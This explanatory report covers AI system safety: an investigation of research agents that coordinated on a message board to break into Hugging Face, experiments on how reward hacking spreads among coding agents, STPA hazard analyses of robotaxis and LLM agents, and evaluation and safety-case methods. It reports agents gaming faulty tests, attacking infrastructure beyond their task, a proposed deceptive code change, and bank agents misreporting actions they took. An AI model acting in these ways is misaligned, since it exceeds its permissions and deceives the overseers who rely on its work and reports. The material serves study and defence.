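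The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so they had to leave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. These agents made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. In one case, the analysis did not make clear that an agent's proposed change to Hugging Face's code was malicious and deceptive. METR could not rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol had sometimes misled it, and it could not run experiments on the research model, which OpenAI had locked away.

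The agents' goals are also uncertain. GPT-5.6 Sol classified the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It labeled about 60% as mainly trying to understand the scorer and about 30% as looking for solutions or records of other agents' attempts. METR did not have time to check these labels in detail.

OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but METR said that all important removals were marked. METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth roughly $400,000. It also acknowledged that concern about discouraging companies from inviting investigators had affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, but it stood by its conclusions.

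### Experiments on how cheating spreads

It is unclear how many of the 700 agents would have attacked anything on their own, because nobody could rerun the week of July 8 without the message board. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied a much milder kind of cheating under controlled conditions. He ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round, and fixed the plan for each experiment in advance. Most of the agents ran on the model gpt-5.6-luna.

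Each agent received a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. The instructions prohibited writing code to suit particular tests and required agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. A cheating agent made the faulty test pass anyway, for example by returning the wrong answer for that one input.

In Vaid's experiment, 7% of agents cheated when working alone. When he put agents in teams with a shared record of everyone's submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. He traced the increase to one sentence telling agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When single agents received that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record but not the sentence.

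In later rounds, 94% of agents cheated if the record contained a teammate's accepted cheat, and 4% if it contained only honest work. This contrast may exaggerate the effect, because a problem on which one agent has cheated may be easier for others to cheat on too. In a separate experiment, Vaid controlled how many accepted cheats the agents saw:

| Model | No accepted cheat | One accepted cheat |
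|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% |

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. The choice of model therefore greatly affects cheating, though the ranking of models may depend on the setting. Vaid cites another 2026 study in which an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

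A cheat in the record could influence other agents by giving them a working method or by implying that cheating was allowed. To separate these effects, Vaid showed agents the same code with different labels. Adding a line that said an audit had reversed the acceptance lowered the cheating rate from 96% to 68%, so the apparent permission mattered, but most agents still used the method without it. A rejected cheat can also set a harmful example if other agents can read it. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them in the record still cheated.

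Warnings worked best before a cheat had been accepted. After an honest agent posted a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated if the record did not label the cheat, compared with 82% if it labeled the cheat as accepted. When agents could see one unlabeled cheat, two warnings reduced the number that cheated from 61 of 80 to 2. An honest agent's note in the shared record explaining why it had stopped had almost no effect.

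Exposure also affected later work. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, even though the record was now empty, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the difference nearly disappeared (39% against 32%). Starting each task with an empty history therefore seems to limit the spread of cheating.

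Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the code of six neighbors. He planted one agent that always cheated and 64 that always submitted correct code. On the first problem, the share of the remaining agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. When the honest agents posted warnings, the share reached only 12%. The cheating rate was 44% among agents with a cheating neighbor and 2% among those without one.

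Copying does not explain all of the cheating. Only six agents in each network, at most about 3% of the 191 that were free to choose, could see the planted cheater's code, yet 11% cheated in the next round. Seeing honest teammates fail may be one reason. In another experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, while none of those with an empty record did. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 submissions in the networks was a cheat, so the spread depended heavily on the task.

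The message board at OpenAI had some of the same features. It held working methods and showed agents that others were using them, and the agents with impossible tasks were unlikely to succeed honestly. The share of agents on the board taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to more than 90% after one of them confirmed a way into Hugging Face's data. But the new method also made the attack more useful to them, so the rise alone doesn't show that they were copying each other. Vaid's experiments make it more plausible that copying contributed, although passing a faulty test is very different from breaking into a company.

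All of Vaid's tasks were programming problems with a faulty test, and in most experiments he planted the first cheat. He recommends labeling work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, and making sure warnings reach the other agents before then. He did not test whether deleting rejected cheats from the record would stop the spread.

The online shop's nearest equivalent is a shared record of settled claims. If several refund agents consult it, they could treat one wrongly paid claim marked "approved" as a precedent. The shop could keep new decisions out of the record until the clerk has checked them, and give each agent the refund policy instead of other agents' recent decisions.

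## How hazards are analysed in a system that includes people

Many AI systems rely on a person as their last safeguard. The refund assistant sends large and suspicious claims to the clerk, whose workload would grow if other agents could read only the decisions a person had checked. The shop needs to know how far it can depend on the clerk. Engineers usually answer such questions by estimating how often a component fails, but this method misses accidents like the double refund, in which no component fails. Such accidents often involve people.

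### Accidents in which every part works

The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) lists failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) among the basic tools of safety engineering. In FMEA, an engineer examines each component in turn and asks how it could fail and what would follow. Fault tree analysis works backward from an accident to the combinations of failures that could produce it. Both methods suit accidents in which one event leads to the next, such as a tank bursting because moisture got in, the metal corroded and the weakened wall gave way under pressure. Engineers can estimate the probability of each event and add a barrier that interrupts the chain.

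Leveson and Thomas (2018) explain in the *STPA Handbook* that such methods assume components behave the same way alone as they do together, with no feedback loops between them. That assumption was accurate enough for older electromechanical machines, but it often isn't for software. Software also doesn't have a failure rate in the way a bolt does. A worn bolt may or may not break on a given day, but a program with a wrong requirement does the wrong thing every time the same situation comes up.

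The handbook's examples include the Mars Polar Lander, whose software had to shut down the descent engines as soon as the spacecraft touched the ground. Sensors on the legs detected the landing, but they also gave false signals when the legs unfolded. This behavior was expected, but the software's requirements did not mention it. The software treated such a signal as a landing and shut down the engines 40 meters above the surface.

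Another example involves car ferries in Washington State. A rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved while its engine was off. Cars parked on a moving ferry do exactly that, so the device disabled all the rental cars, and the ferries could not unload until enough tow trucks arrived. An engineer using FMEA on the device would probably have asked what happens if it fails to stop a thief, but in this case the device worked as designed on every car.

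### Safety as a problem of control

Leveson instead treats safety as a problem of control. A controller, which may be a person, a program or an organization, gives commands to a process and receives feedback about it. The controller chooses its commands using a process model, which is its picture of the process's state. Accidents can happen when that picture is wrong, as it was when the software registered a landing while the lander was still in the air.

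Feedback matters for people too. At the University of Graz, pilots kept breaking the pedals of a flight simulator, although the same pedals held up in the real aircraft. The simulator did not reproduce the small dip of the nose that pilots feel when a plane comes to a stop, so they braked longer and harder than necessary. Stronger pedals or stricter training might have helped, but the best solution was to add the missing movement to the software.

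Leveson and Thomas's method for finding such problems in advance is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). It has four steps:

1. **Define the losses and hazards.** A loss is an outcome that the people affected find unacceptable, and a hazard is a system state that can lead to one. Reversing a hazard gives a constraint, which states what the system must never do.
2. **Draw the control structure.** The diagram shows who or what gives commands to whom, and what feedback comes back.
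3. **Find the unsafe control actions.** For each command, the analyst asks whether a hazard could follow if the command never comes, comes when it should not, comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or lasts for the wrong length of time.
4. **Find the loss scenarios.** These are the reasons why a controller might give an unsafe command, or why a safe command might have no effect.

The timing question in step 3 ("too early, too late, out of order" in Thomas's 2020 *STPA Introduction*) is important because a correct command from a controller that works as designed can still be unsafe if it arrives late.

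### Waymo's cars in the San Francisco blackout

On December 20, 2025, a fire at a PG&E substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's driverless cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Before crossing, a car sometimes sends a remote reviewer a request to confirm that it may go. The reviewer sends advice but does not drive the car, according to Axios's *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

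According to the timeline in Waymo's (2026) filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, some traffic signals were out by noon, but the cars had no notable trouble with them for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., the cars' requests for confirmation began to rise well above their usual number, and reviewers took longer to answer. Because the cars wait for an answer, some stood at intersections where the signals were out and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. and hurried to park the cars or call them back.

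Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that met the commission's definition of a car unable to proceed without outside help. In more than 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. In the rest, people had to retrieve it. Some stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic, so the total overstates the effect of late confirmations.

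*Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, by the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA), summarizes a city hearing on the blackout. It refers to more than 1,500 stalled cars, apparently because it counts stops as cars. It also reports that at least three Waymo cars got in the way of emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire itself. City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and emergency personnel waited on hold for 53 minutes in at least one case, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*.

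A simplified STPA of the blackout could start with two losses: somebody is hurt in a collision, or somebody is hurt because help comes too late. The corresponding hazards are a car that enters an intersection while another vehicle is crossing, and a car that stands where it blocks the street. In the control structure, operations managers run the service, reviewers answer the cars' requests, and the driving software controls each car. Step 3 then gives a table like this for two of the commands:

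| The command | Reviewer confirms that a car may cross | Managers suspend the service |
|---|---|---|
| Never comes | The car stays where it is and blocks the street | More cars keep arriving at dark signals |
| Comes when it should not | The car crosses in front of another vehicle | Passengers lose their ride for no good reason |
| Comes too late | The car blocks the street, perhaps in front of an ambulance | Many cars are already waiting in traffic |
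| Ends too soon | Does not apply, since a confirmation is a single message | Cars return while the signals are still dark |

The unsafe control action that led to blocked streets during the blackout was a confirmation that came too late. A car could correctly identify a dark signal, make a reasonable request for confirmation and receive the right answer, but still block an ambulance. In the events behind Waymo's construction-zone recalls, by contrast, cars misjudged the road.

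### A queue that tests of one car would not reveal

In step 4, the analyst works out why the confirmations came late. The cars share a limited number of reviewers, and a power cut makes many cars send requests at once. A test of one car would not reveal this, because the cars crossed only about eight dark signals each on average, and a test car could have crossed that many on an ordinary day with every request answered promptly.

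Waymo declined to tell the city how many remote operators it has for its fleet, so the following numbers are only an illustration. Suppose 20 reviewers can each handle 30 requests an hour, or 600 in total. If 900 requests arrive every hour, the backlog grows by 300 an hour. After one hour, a new request has 300 others ahead of it and waits 300/600 of an hour, or 30 minutes. In general, if a requests arrive per hour and the reviewers can handle c, with a greater than c, the wait after t hours is

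(a − c)t / c.

| Requests per hour | Backlog after one hour | Wait for a new request |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | None | Short |
| 600 | None | Short |
| 700 | 100 | 10 minutes |
| 900 | 300 | 30 minutes |
| 1,200 | 600 | 60 minutes |

Requests arrive unevenly, so short waits would begin somewhat before requests reach 600 an hour. Still, the reviewers can seem to have plenty of capacity until requests pass that limit, after which the delay grows for as long as the surge lasts. With 829 cars, 900 requests an hour would be only about one per car, which would hardly stand out in a test. The backlog would also outlast the surge. If requests fell to 400 an hour, the reviewers would need another hour and a half to clear the 300 waiting.

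The real delays may have been worse than such a calculation suggests. Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, noticed that some of the robotaxis were blocking others. If five cars are stopped in a line, confirming that the last one may go doesn't help until the first one moves. Smith suspected that companies lack good systems for deciding which requests to answer first, and that this could lengthen delays well beyond what a staff shortage would cause.

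Waymo later attributed the delays to the backlog, although some experts had first suspected that the cars had lost their cellular connection. Its repairs suggest two reasons why nobody dealt with the backlog sooner. One is missing feedback, since Waymo has added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals so that staff can respond faster. The other is an outdated assumption, since Waymo introduced the confirmations as a precaution during its early deployment and said after the delays that it was adapting them to its current scale.

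Waymo can also now tell its cars that a whole region has lost power, so that they "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark signals, Waymo's Chinmay Jain said in ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). In the illustration, removing a third of the 900 requests would stop the backlog from growing. But the confirmations were meant to keep cars from crossing at the wrong moment, so this change reduces the hazard from the backlog by removing a protection against unsafe crossings. The thousands of successful crossings make that a reasonable choice, although Waymo has not said how many of them followed a reviewer's confirmation.

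Another remedy would make the wait for help less dangerous. Smith distinguishes between a car that keeps moving safely or reaches a safe state while it waits and one that simply stops in a lane of traffic. A car that pulled over would still delay its passenger, but it would not block an ambulance.

Philip Koopman, an expert on the safety of self-driving vehicles, told Fortune (2025) that what happened during the blackout looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. He is right that the shortage was in operations, but the rule that made the cars wait in traffic was part of their design, and the shortage would have mattered less without it.

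### The safety driver in Tempe

Adding reviewers would have shortened the queue in San Francisco, but it would not have ensured that each reviewer paid attention. On March 18, 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat behind the wheel to supervise the automated driving system. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

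| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 6 | The operator looked down toward her phone, which was streaming a television show |
| 5.6 | The system detected the pedestrian but classified her as a vehicle, and later as an unknown object and a bicyclist |
| 1.2 | The system determined that a collision was imminent and left the response to the operator |
| About 1 | The operator looked up |
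| 0.02 | The operator began to steer away |

Uber had designed the system not to brake in an emergency if braking could only reduce the force of a collision, and relied on the operator instead. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and respond, probably enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It found that the probable cause was the operator's distraction, and that Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision of its operators, the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing contributed.

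The operator was not doing her job, but the design relied heavily on her. The system left her to handle the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, and the NTSB found that when she looked up about a second before impact, it was too late to avoid the collision. She could therefore have prevented it only by noticing the danger before the system did. The tablet she used to communicate with the system showed no alerts immediately before the crash.

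Uber had removed other safeguards. The car, a Volvo, came with collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but Uber turned these off while its own system was driving. About five months before the crash, Uber had also reduced the crew from two operators to one. The second operator may have seemed unnecessary because a new tablet had made it easier to record observations. But that person could also have spotted a hazard or reminded the driver to watch the road. Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors said they rarely reviewed the videos.

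Replacing a careless operator with a conscientious one would have helped, but probably not enough. The NTSB reviewed research from settings as varied as air traffic control and shipping and concluded that people are "very poor" at watching an automated system for failures. They also get worse at it as failures become rarer, so the same human reviewer may catch a smaller share of failures when the model improves.

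Suppose the refund assistant gets 10% of claims wrong, and the clerk, who finds mistakes all day, misses 10% of those mistakes. Wrong decisions then get past both on 1% of claims. The shop installs a better model that gets only 0.1% of claims wrong. If the clerk stayed equally alert, 0.01% of claims would be decided wrongly. But a clerk who checks 200 claims a day would now meet about one mistake a week, and might miss 70% of them, which would raise the figure to 0.07%. That is still much lower than the original 1%, but seven times what the shop would expect if it assumed the clerk still missed only 10% of mistakes.

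After the crash, Uber put a second operator back in its test cars and limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift. It also installed cameras that alert the operator and notify a supervisor when the operator looks away from the road for several seconds. In STPA's terms, before the crash the company had treated the operator as a controller without getting feedback on whether she was performing that role.

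### Studies of language-model systems

Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, adapted STPA to an agent that resolves calendar conflicts and can list events, change them and send email. In their example, a user books an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a meeting. The agent moves the meeting and mentions the appointment in its email to the user's colleagues, even though there is no attacker and each tool works as it should.

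Doshi and colleagues began with what each person affected would want from the agent. The user values privacy, so a leak of private information is a loss, while the other people in the meeting value prompt notice of changes. From these they derived two requirements, which they turned into rules that software outside the model could enforce:

- An email must not contain information that is private to people other than its recipient, unless the user agrees.
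- Every change to an event must lead to one email to each person attending.

The two rules have to fit together. A very cautious developer could forbid all email once the agent has listed the user's events, but then an agent that needs the list to find a conflict couldn't email anyone about the new time. Doshi and colleagues therefore sort actions into those the software blocks, requires, allows or refers to the user. They want the user to confirm only decisions that could lead to a real loss, because people who get too many confirmation requests stop reading them carefully.

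Doshi and colleagues tested the idea on a formal model of the agent, using a program that searches every possible sequence of steps up to a set length. The program quickly found leaks of private data without the rules but found none with them, and the rules still let the agent reschedule events and notify people. The result depends on private data being labelled correctly, and they had yet to build the software that would enforce the rules in a real agent.

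In *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) analysed a less sensitive product, an assistant that recommends hiking trails. They used the language model GPT-4o to suggest who might be affected, what those people could lose and how. For 20 groups of people, they listed 145 losses and 1,159 hazards, then merged the hazards into 50. They said they would not otherwise have anticipated one of these hazards, that the assistant might recommend trails in ecologically sensitive areas or during dangerous conditions.

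The later steps also helped Hong and colleagues improve their own safeguards. They had planned a dashboard for monitoring the assistant. When they asked how this could go wrong, they realized that nothing in the plan ensured that anyone would check it regularly, or keep checking after too many notifications. Uber's videos had the same weakness and were rarely watched.

Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, analysed a coding agent inside a generic company that develops advanced AI. They assumed the company already had monitoring, human review and restricted permissions. Using STPA, they found that a command to stop the agent could come too late, either because a warning is waiting in a queue or because the company takes too long to decide. This is the same kind of unsafe control action as in San Francisco, except that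 here the delay lets a process continue when it should stop.

Carlucci and colleagues also used two related methods. They used one to find gaps in the control structure planned in published safety frameworks and related documents, and found a named role with authority to expand an AI system's deployment but none with authority to reduce it. They used the other to examine how ordinary variations in people's work can add up. The results suggested that permissions, alert thresholds and review requirements could all loosen over time under the same pressure to work faster. They also suggested that human reviewers, who receive the agent's explanation along with its code, may check whether the code fits the explanation instead of judging the code independently. More time for each review would not necessarily solve this.

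Carlucci and colleagues did not confirm these possible problems at any company. They worked from public documents, so a role that seems to be missing may exist without appearing in them. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) likewise analyzed a published scenario. He found that staff might detect an agent leaking secrets but delay shutting it down because of pressure to finish important research. OpenAI's staff noticed the agents' message board in June 2026 and let the run continue, so detecting a problem does not guarantee a timely command to stop.

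### How much work the analysis takes

The effort that hazard analysis takes varies too widely for a single estimate to be useful. In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) applied STPA to three kinds of AI system and described how they gathered the information. Mylius reports on an earlier trial at Google that concerned the reliability of its services.

| Analysis | Reported effort |
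|---|---|
| Google's services | Two engineers, part-time for five months |
| Warning system for infections in premature babies (Rismani and colleagues) | One preliminary meeting and a published paper on the system |
| Automated insulin doses (Rismani and colleagues) | Monthly meetings with two researchers for eight months |
| Image generators for storyboards (Rismani and colleagues) | Eight interviews and a workshop with 15 participants |
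| Trail assistant (Hong and colleagues) | A few minutes and less than $2 to generate the hazards, plus people's time to review the results |

The Google trial found defects whose earlier discovery would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. Preventing those incidents would be worth many times the work of two part-time engineers, though Google may have chosen a service where it expected the method to help.

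Leveson and Thomas say that STPA has proved much less costly than traditional hazard analysis. Hong and colleagues call it labor-intensive and poorly suited to rapid software development. Both can be right, because an aircraft maker has to do some kind of hazard analysis anyway and may save money by switching to STPA, whereas most software teams do none, so all of the work is extra for them.

Language models can reduce the effort, especially for the repetitive questions in steps 3 and 4, but they introduce their own hazards. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to an AI tool that performs hazard analyses. The hazards it identifies include a tampered system description that steers the analysis and a report emailed with unresolved errors. Carlucci and colleagues, who used language models to suggest scenarios, warn that the suggestions can skew which scenarios people consider. They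 advise treating the results as candidates, not as a complete list.

### Dependence on the analyst and the lack of probabilities

Carlucci and colleagues accept that different analysts would plausibly draw different control structures from the same sources and find different hazards. This is a serious limitation, because an analyst who drew only one Waymo car and one reviewer could follow all four steps carefully and never find the queue. The analyst would have to draw the whole fleet to find it, which is easy to suggest now that the blackout has happened.

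There is some evidence that people could have done so beforehand. Smith and a colleague, Matthew Wansley, had already called for emergency plans that covered overwhelmed remote assistants. Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser to the US government, told Axios that the blackout was "not an edge case", because California loses power all the time. Leveson and Thomas also report comparisons in which analysts studied a system without knowing it had been in an accident, and in some of these only STPA found the cause. Such comparisons are the right kind of test, but Leveson and Thomas developed the method themselves, and the handbook gives few details.

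STPA's defenders reply that the method makes the analyst's judgments visible. Someone looking at a diagram with one car and one reviewer can ask where the other cars are. Traditional methods also depend on judgment, though a precise result can make this less obvious. For example, the maker of one aircraft battery calculated that a cell would vent, or release gas, once in 10 million flight hours, but two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013.

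The lack of probabilities is harder to defend in general, because a company with 50 hazards has to decide which to deal with first. STPA helps a little by linking every unsafe control action to particular losses, so the company can start with those that could cause the worst losses, but it doesn't show which are likely. Where data are sparse, though, a made-up probability would be worse than none. Carlucci and colleagues deliberately gave no estimates for a loss of control over advanced AI, since there have been no catastrophic cases to count and there is no accepted way to break the path to one into measurable steps. Mylius similarly argues that expert judgment may be the best available method for risks with so little data.

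For ordinary products, companies can collect the missing numbers. Once an analysis has identified a late confirmation as dangerous, a company can measure how many requests arrive in an hour and how many its reviewers can answer. Carlucci and colleagues recommend tracking similar quantities for coding agents, including the time from an alert to an intervention and the amount of agent-written code relative to the reviewers' capacity. For the refund assistant, the shop could record how long claims wait for the clerk and how many known bad test claims the clerk catches. If either figure got worse, the shop could send the clerk fewer claims or hire a second clerk before customers noticed.

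## How a whole system is tested and argued to be safe

The shop can measure waiting times and missed errors only once the refund assistant is running. Until then it depends on tests, and the easiest results to get are those the decision model's developer has already published. These model evaluations give the model a fixed set of inputs and measure how often its outputs meet some standard. Strictly, the results apply only to the version tested, with the instructions, tools and filters it had at the time. The shop will write its own instructions and connect its own tools, and the developer may replace that version a month later.

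### One bank assistant in five harnesses

Huyut (2026), in *The Harness Is the Model*, measured the effect of the harness in a setting close to the refund assistant. He gave four open-weight models the same 156 requests from customers of a simulated bank. In one harness, ordinary software ran every lookup in advance and the model returned a decision. In the other four, the model chose its own tools. One of these made it search for the bank's rules instead of receiving them all, one added eighty harmless entries of customer history, and one had a second copy of the model review every action and message. The table shows how often each model did what the rules required:

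| Model | Lookups in advance | Own choice of tools | Search for rules | Long history | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 88.5% | 84.6% | 89.7% | 85.9% | 92.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 88.5% | 88.5% | 87.8% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 91.7% | 89.7% | 82.1% | 88.5% | 93.6% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 93.6% | 92.3% | 89.7% | 91.7% | 92.3% |
| All | 90.5% | 88.8% | 87.3% | 88.5% | 92.1% |

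The averages differ little, but the Qwen model ranked first with a reviewer and last when it had to search for the rules. A bank that tested models in only one of these harnesses could have picked the wrong model for the other. The evidence that a harness's effect depends on the model fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.07), so there is little reason to trust the exact rankings.

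Some failures barely depended on the harness. Customers may withdraw from a loan within 14 days of signing, and the models often got this rule wrong. The reviewer reduced overall violations from 9.6% to 6.4%, but it did not help with this rule, probably because it miscounted the days in the same way. Ordinary code that counts the days would work better.

Huyut scored the actions the models took. In 26% of the violations, the model told the customer that it had not done what it had just done, so anyone grading the conversations alone would have counted these as correct refusals. In a first, easier version of the test, every harness scored at least 97.3%, and clear differences appeared only after Huyut lengthened the rulebook, replaced day counts with dates and made customers argue. He used medium-sized models with their reasoning turned off, so stronger ones may do better.

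Other tests have found larger effects. In *HarnessRisk* (2026), changing the harness could change the share of successful attacks on the same model more than fourfold. A harness can also change the test questions themselves. In Gringras's comparison, the only harness that clearly lowered average safety scores split each question among several workers and usually dropped the multiple-choice options. Removing the options can shift scores on the same questions by 5 to 20 points, so the lower scores don't necessarily mean that the model had become less safe.

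### OpenAI's hundredfold reduction

OpenAI reported the largest effect. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, the company built an evaluation of how often a model tries to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym, the test in which the attack began. OpenAI found that these attempts can be more than a hundred times less frequent when the model runs with the production harness and standing instructions than with the lighter, generic instructions it uses to evaluate research models.

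OpenAI designed this measurement after the incident, when it already knew which behavior to look for. It tested its own product on one evaluation and called the experiments preliminary. In its report, OpenAI attributes the result to the ChatGPT harness in one passage and to the Codex harness in another. METR's investigators did not see the report before publication or check its claims.

A hundredfold reduction can also leave a lot of risk. If one agent in 20 tried to break out in the research harness, one in 2,000 would still try in the production harness, and a run of 20,000 agents would contain about ten of them. The reduction helps only where the company uses the production harness. OpenAI's agents attacked from a research environment that didn't have it, so a test of the product would have falsely reassured the company about the same model used elsewhere in the company.

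### Does the tested model match the one in use?

A business that copies the developer's harness exactly still needs to know that it is getting the model the developer evaluated. *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, an audit presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, covers the public documentation of 13 providers, seven that develop models and six that host them. The audit looked for a version name for the model the developer evaluated, a version name customers can read from the service, and a clear account of when a change leads to a new evaluation or limits the earlier claims. No provider supplied all three.

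The auditors also ran four small probes of live services:

- They examined safe replies that steer the user elsewhere without refusing, which a simple count of refusals would miss.
- They compared DeepSeek V3 at different access points.
- They compared languages within a single deployment.
- They repeated prompts over 30 days, using settings meant to remove randomness.

If a deployed system's behavior varies, probes can't show why, because a new model, a changed filter and a different hosting setup may look the same from outside.

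*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) found the same gap at nine developers that offer their own models online. Seven published safety measurements, but none let an outsider confirm that the model answering a request was the one measured. For instance, the name "deepseek-chat" stayed the same through ten documented releases in 19 months. One person did the scoring, and a co-author then checked the evidence. The gap is avoidable, since the hosting company Replicate already identifies each version by a hash, a code computed from the version's contents that changes whenever those contents change.

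Updating one model can break parts of the system that nobody changed. For example, some filters work on a model's embeddings, the vectors it uses to represent text. In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues simulated an update by shifting these vectors by about one degree. The chance that a filter would rank a random harmful input above a random harmless one fell from 85% to 50%, which is no better than guessing. The filter made 72% of its mistakes with high confidence, so a monitor that looked for uncertain answers would have missed most of them. Real updates may shift the vectors in other ways. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* proves that tests of a model's visible answers, however thorough, cannot guarantee that it will stay aligned after an update.

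### How much a clean test proves

Suppose the shop runs the complete assistant on 3,000 test claims and finds no failure. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/3,000 = 0.1%.

At a million runs a day, that bound still allows 1,000 failures a day. Lowering it to one failure a day would take about three million test runs without a failure.

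The calculation assumes that the test claims resemble real ones and that each adds new information. If the 3,000 runs were 300 emails repeated ten times each, the shop might have tested only 300 situations, and the bound would be closer to 1%. NIST, the US standards institute, has warned that common ways of reporting benchmark results rely on implicit assumptions like these and may misstate the uncertainty.

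Testing takes more work when components come in several versions. Five components with four versions each make 4⁵ = 1,024 possible systems, and running each one 3,000 times would take more than three million runs. Testers can run fewer tests by choosing 16 combinations that pair every version of each component with every version of every other component at least once. These will catch a fault that appears whenever two particular versions are used together, but they include only a quarter of the possible three-version combinations. Spera's theorem is a reminder that some dangers arise only when three parts are combined. The shop can avoid most of this extra testing by fixing one version of every component and testing again after each change, provided its suppliers let it fix the version and tell it about changes.

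### Would the agent pass the same test twice?

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran every task five times to find out how repeatable agents are. They tested 15 models on general assistance, such as web research, and on simulated customer service that included refunds and cancellations. They then rephrased the instructions, made tools fail and changed data formats. One of their 12 measures scores consistency on a task as

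(2p − 1)²,

where p is the share of successful runs. An agent that always succeeds scores 1, and so does one that always fails, because both are repeatable. Success in four runs out of five gives only 0.36.

Across models released over 24 months, accuracy improved much more than reliability in this broad sense. Reliability rose moderately in customer service and hardly at all in general assistance. Most models handled tool failures well, but many were still sensitive to rephrased instructions, which is a problem for a shop whose customers all write differently. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation in customer service for every model.

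Rabanser and colleagues left safety out of their overall score because an average could make an agent look good even if it did catastrophic harm in 1% of cases. They argue that how reliable an agent must be should depend on its autonomy. An agent that fails unpredictably on one task in ten may be useful to a clerk who reads its proposals, but unacceptable if it pays claims itself. They used one harness per benchmark, and the newest models they tested date from mid-2026. They dropped 24 of the 50 airline tasks in the customer-service test because other researchers had found errors in them.

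### Regression tests, staged release and incident logs

A regression test repeats a stored set of cases after each change. *RADE* (2026) includes a simple measure for comparing version t with the next one:

D = Pr[gₜ(x) ≠ gₜ₊₁(x)],

where g(x) is the outcome for request x, such as pay, refuse or ask the clerk. If 40 of 500 stored claims get a different outcome, D is 8%, and the shop should read those 40. Some of the changes may be improvements.

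Comparing overall success rates would hide much of this. In *From Evidence to Action* (2026), two harnesses for one Qwen model had different outcomes on 134 of 570 cases. Only the first succeeded on 75 of them and only the second on the other 59, so their overall success rates differed by less than three percentage points. The shop also needs fresh cases, because stored claims can't show how the assistant handles a new product or a new kind of fraud.

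A staged release limits the harm from failures the tests missed. *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection* (2025) describes a platform for filters on which engineers never alter a released version. They run the new version beside the old one, first as a "shadow" whose decisions have no effect, then for a growing share of customers, and can switch back immediately. If a new version fails once in 1,000 runs, giving it 1% of a million daily runs causes about ten failures on the first day instead of 1,000. But engineers can't learn from a shadow run how customers would respond to its decisions, so they wouldn't see a customer write again because she never received her confirmation. Switching back also doesn't recover payments that have already been made.

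Incident logs record failures that nobody thought to test for, and each failure can become a new regression test. Huyut's results show why a log should record the assistant's actions as well as its messages. Someone also has to act on what the log records. After letting the ExploitGym run continue in June, OpenAI introduced a rule that staff should pause an activity if they receive a serious alert and can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

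### A safety case for the refund assistant

A safety case makes a claim about one system in one use, presents such evidence for it, and explains why the evidence supports the claim. Suppose the shop handles 10,000 refund requests a month, averaging $64 each. The main claim in its safety case might be that, for American customers and amounts up to $200, the assistant pays less than $1,000 a month in refunds that the policy does not allow, and never sends one customer's data to another.

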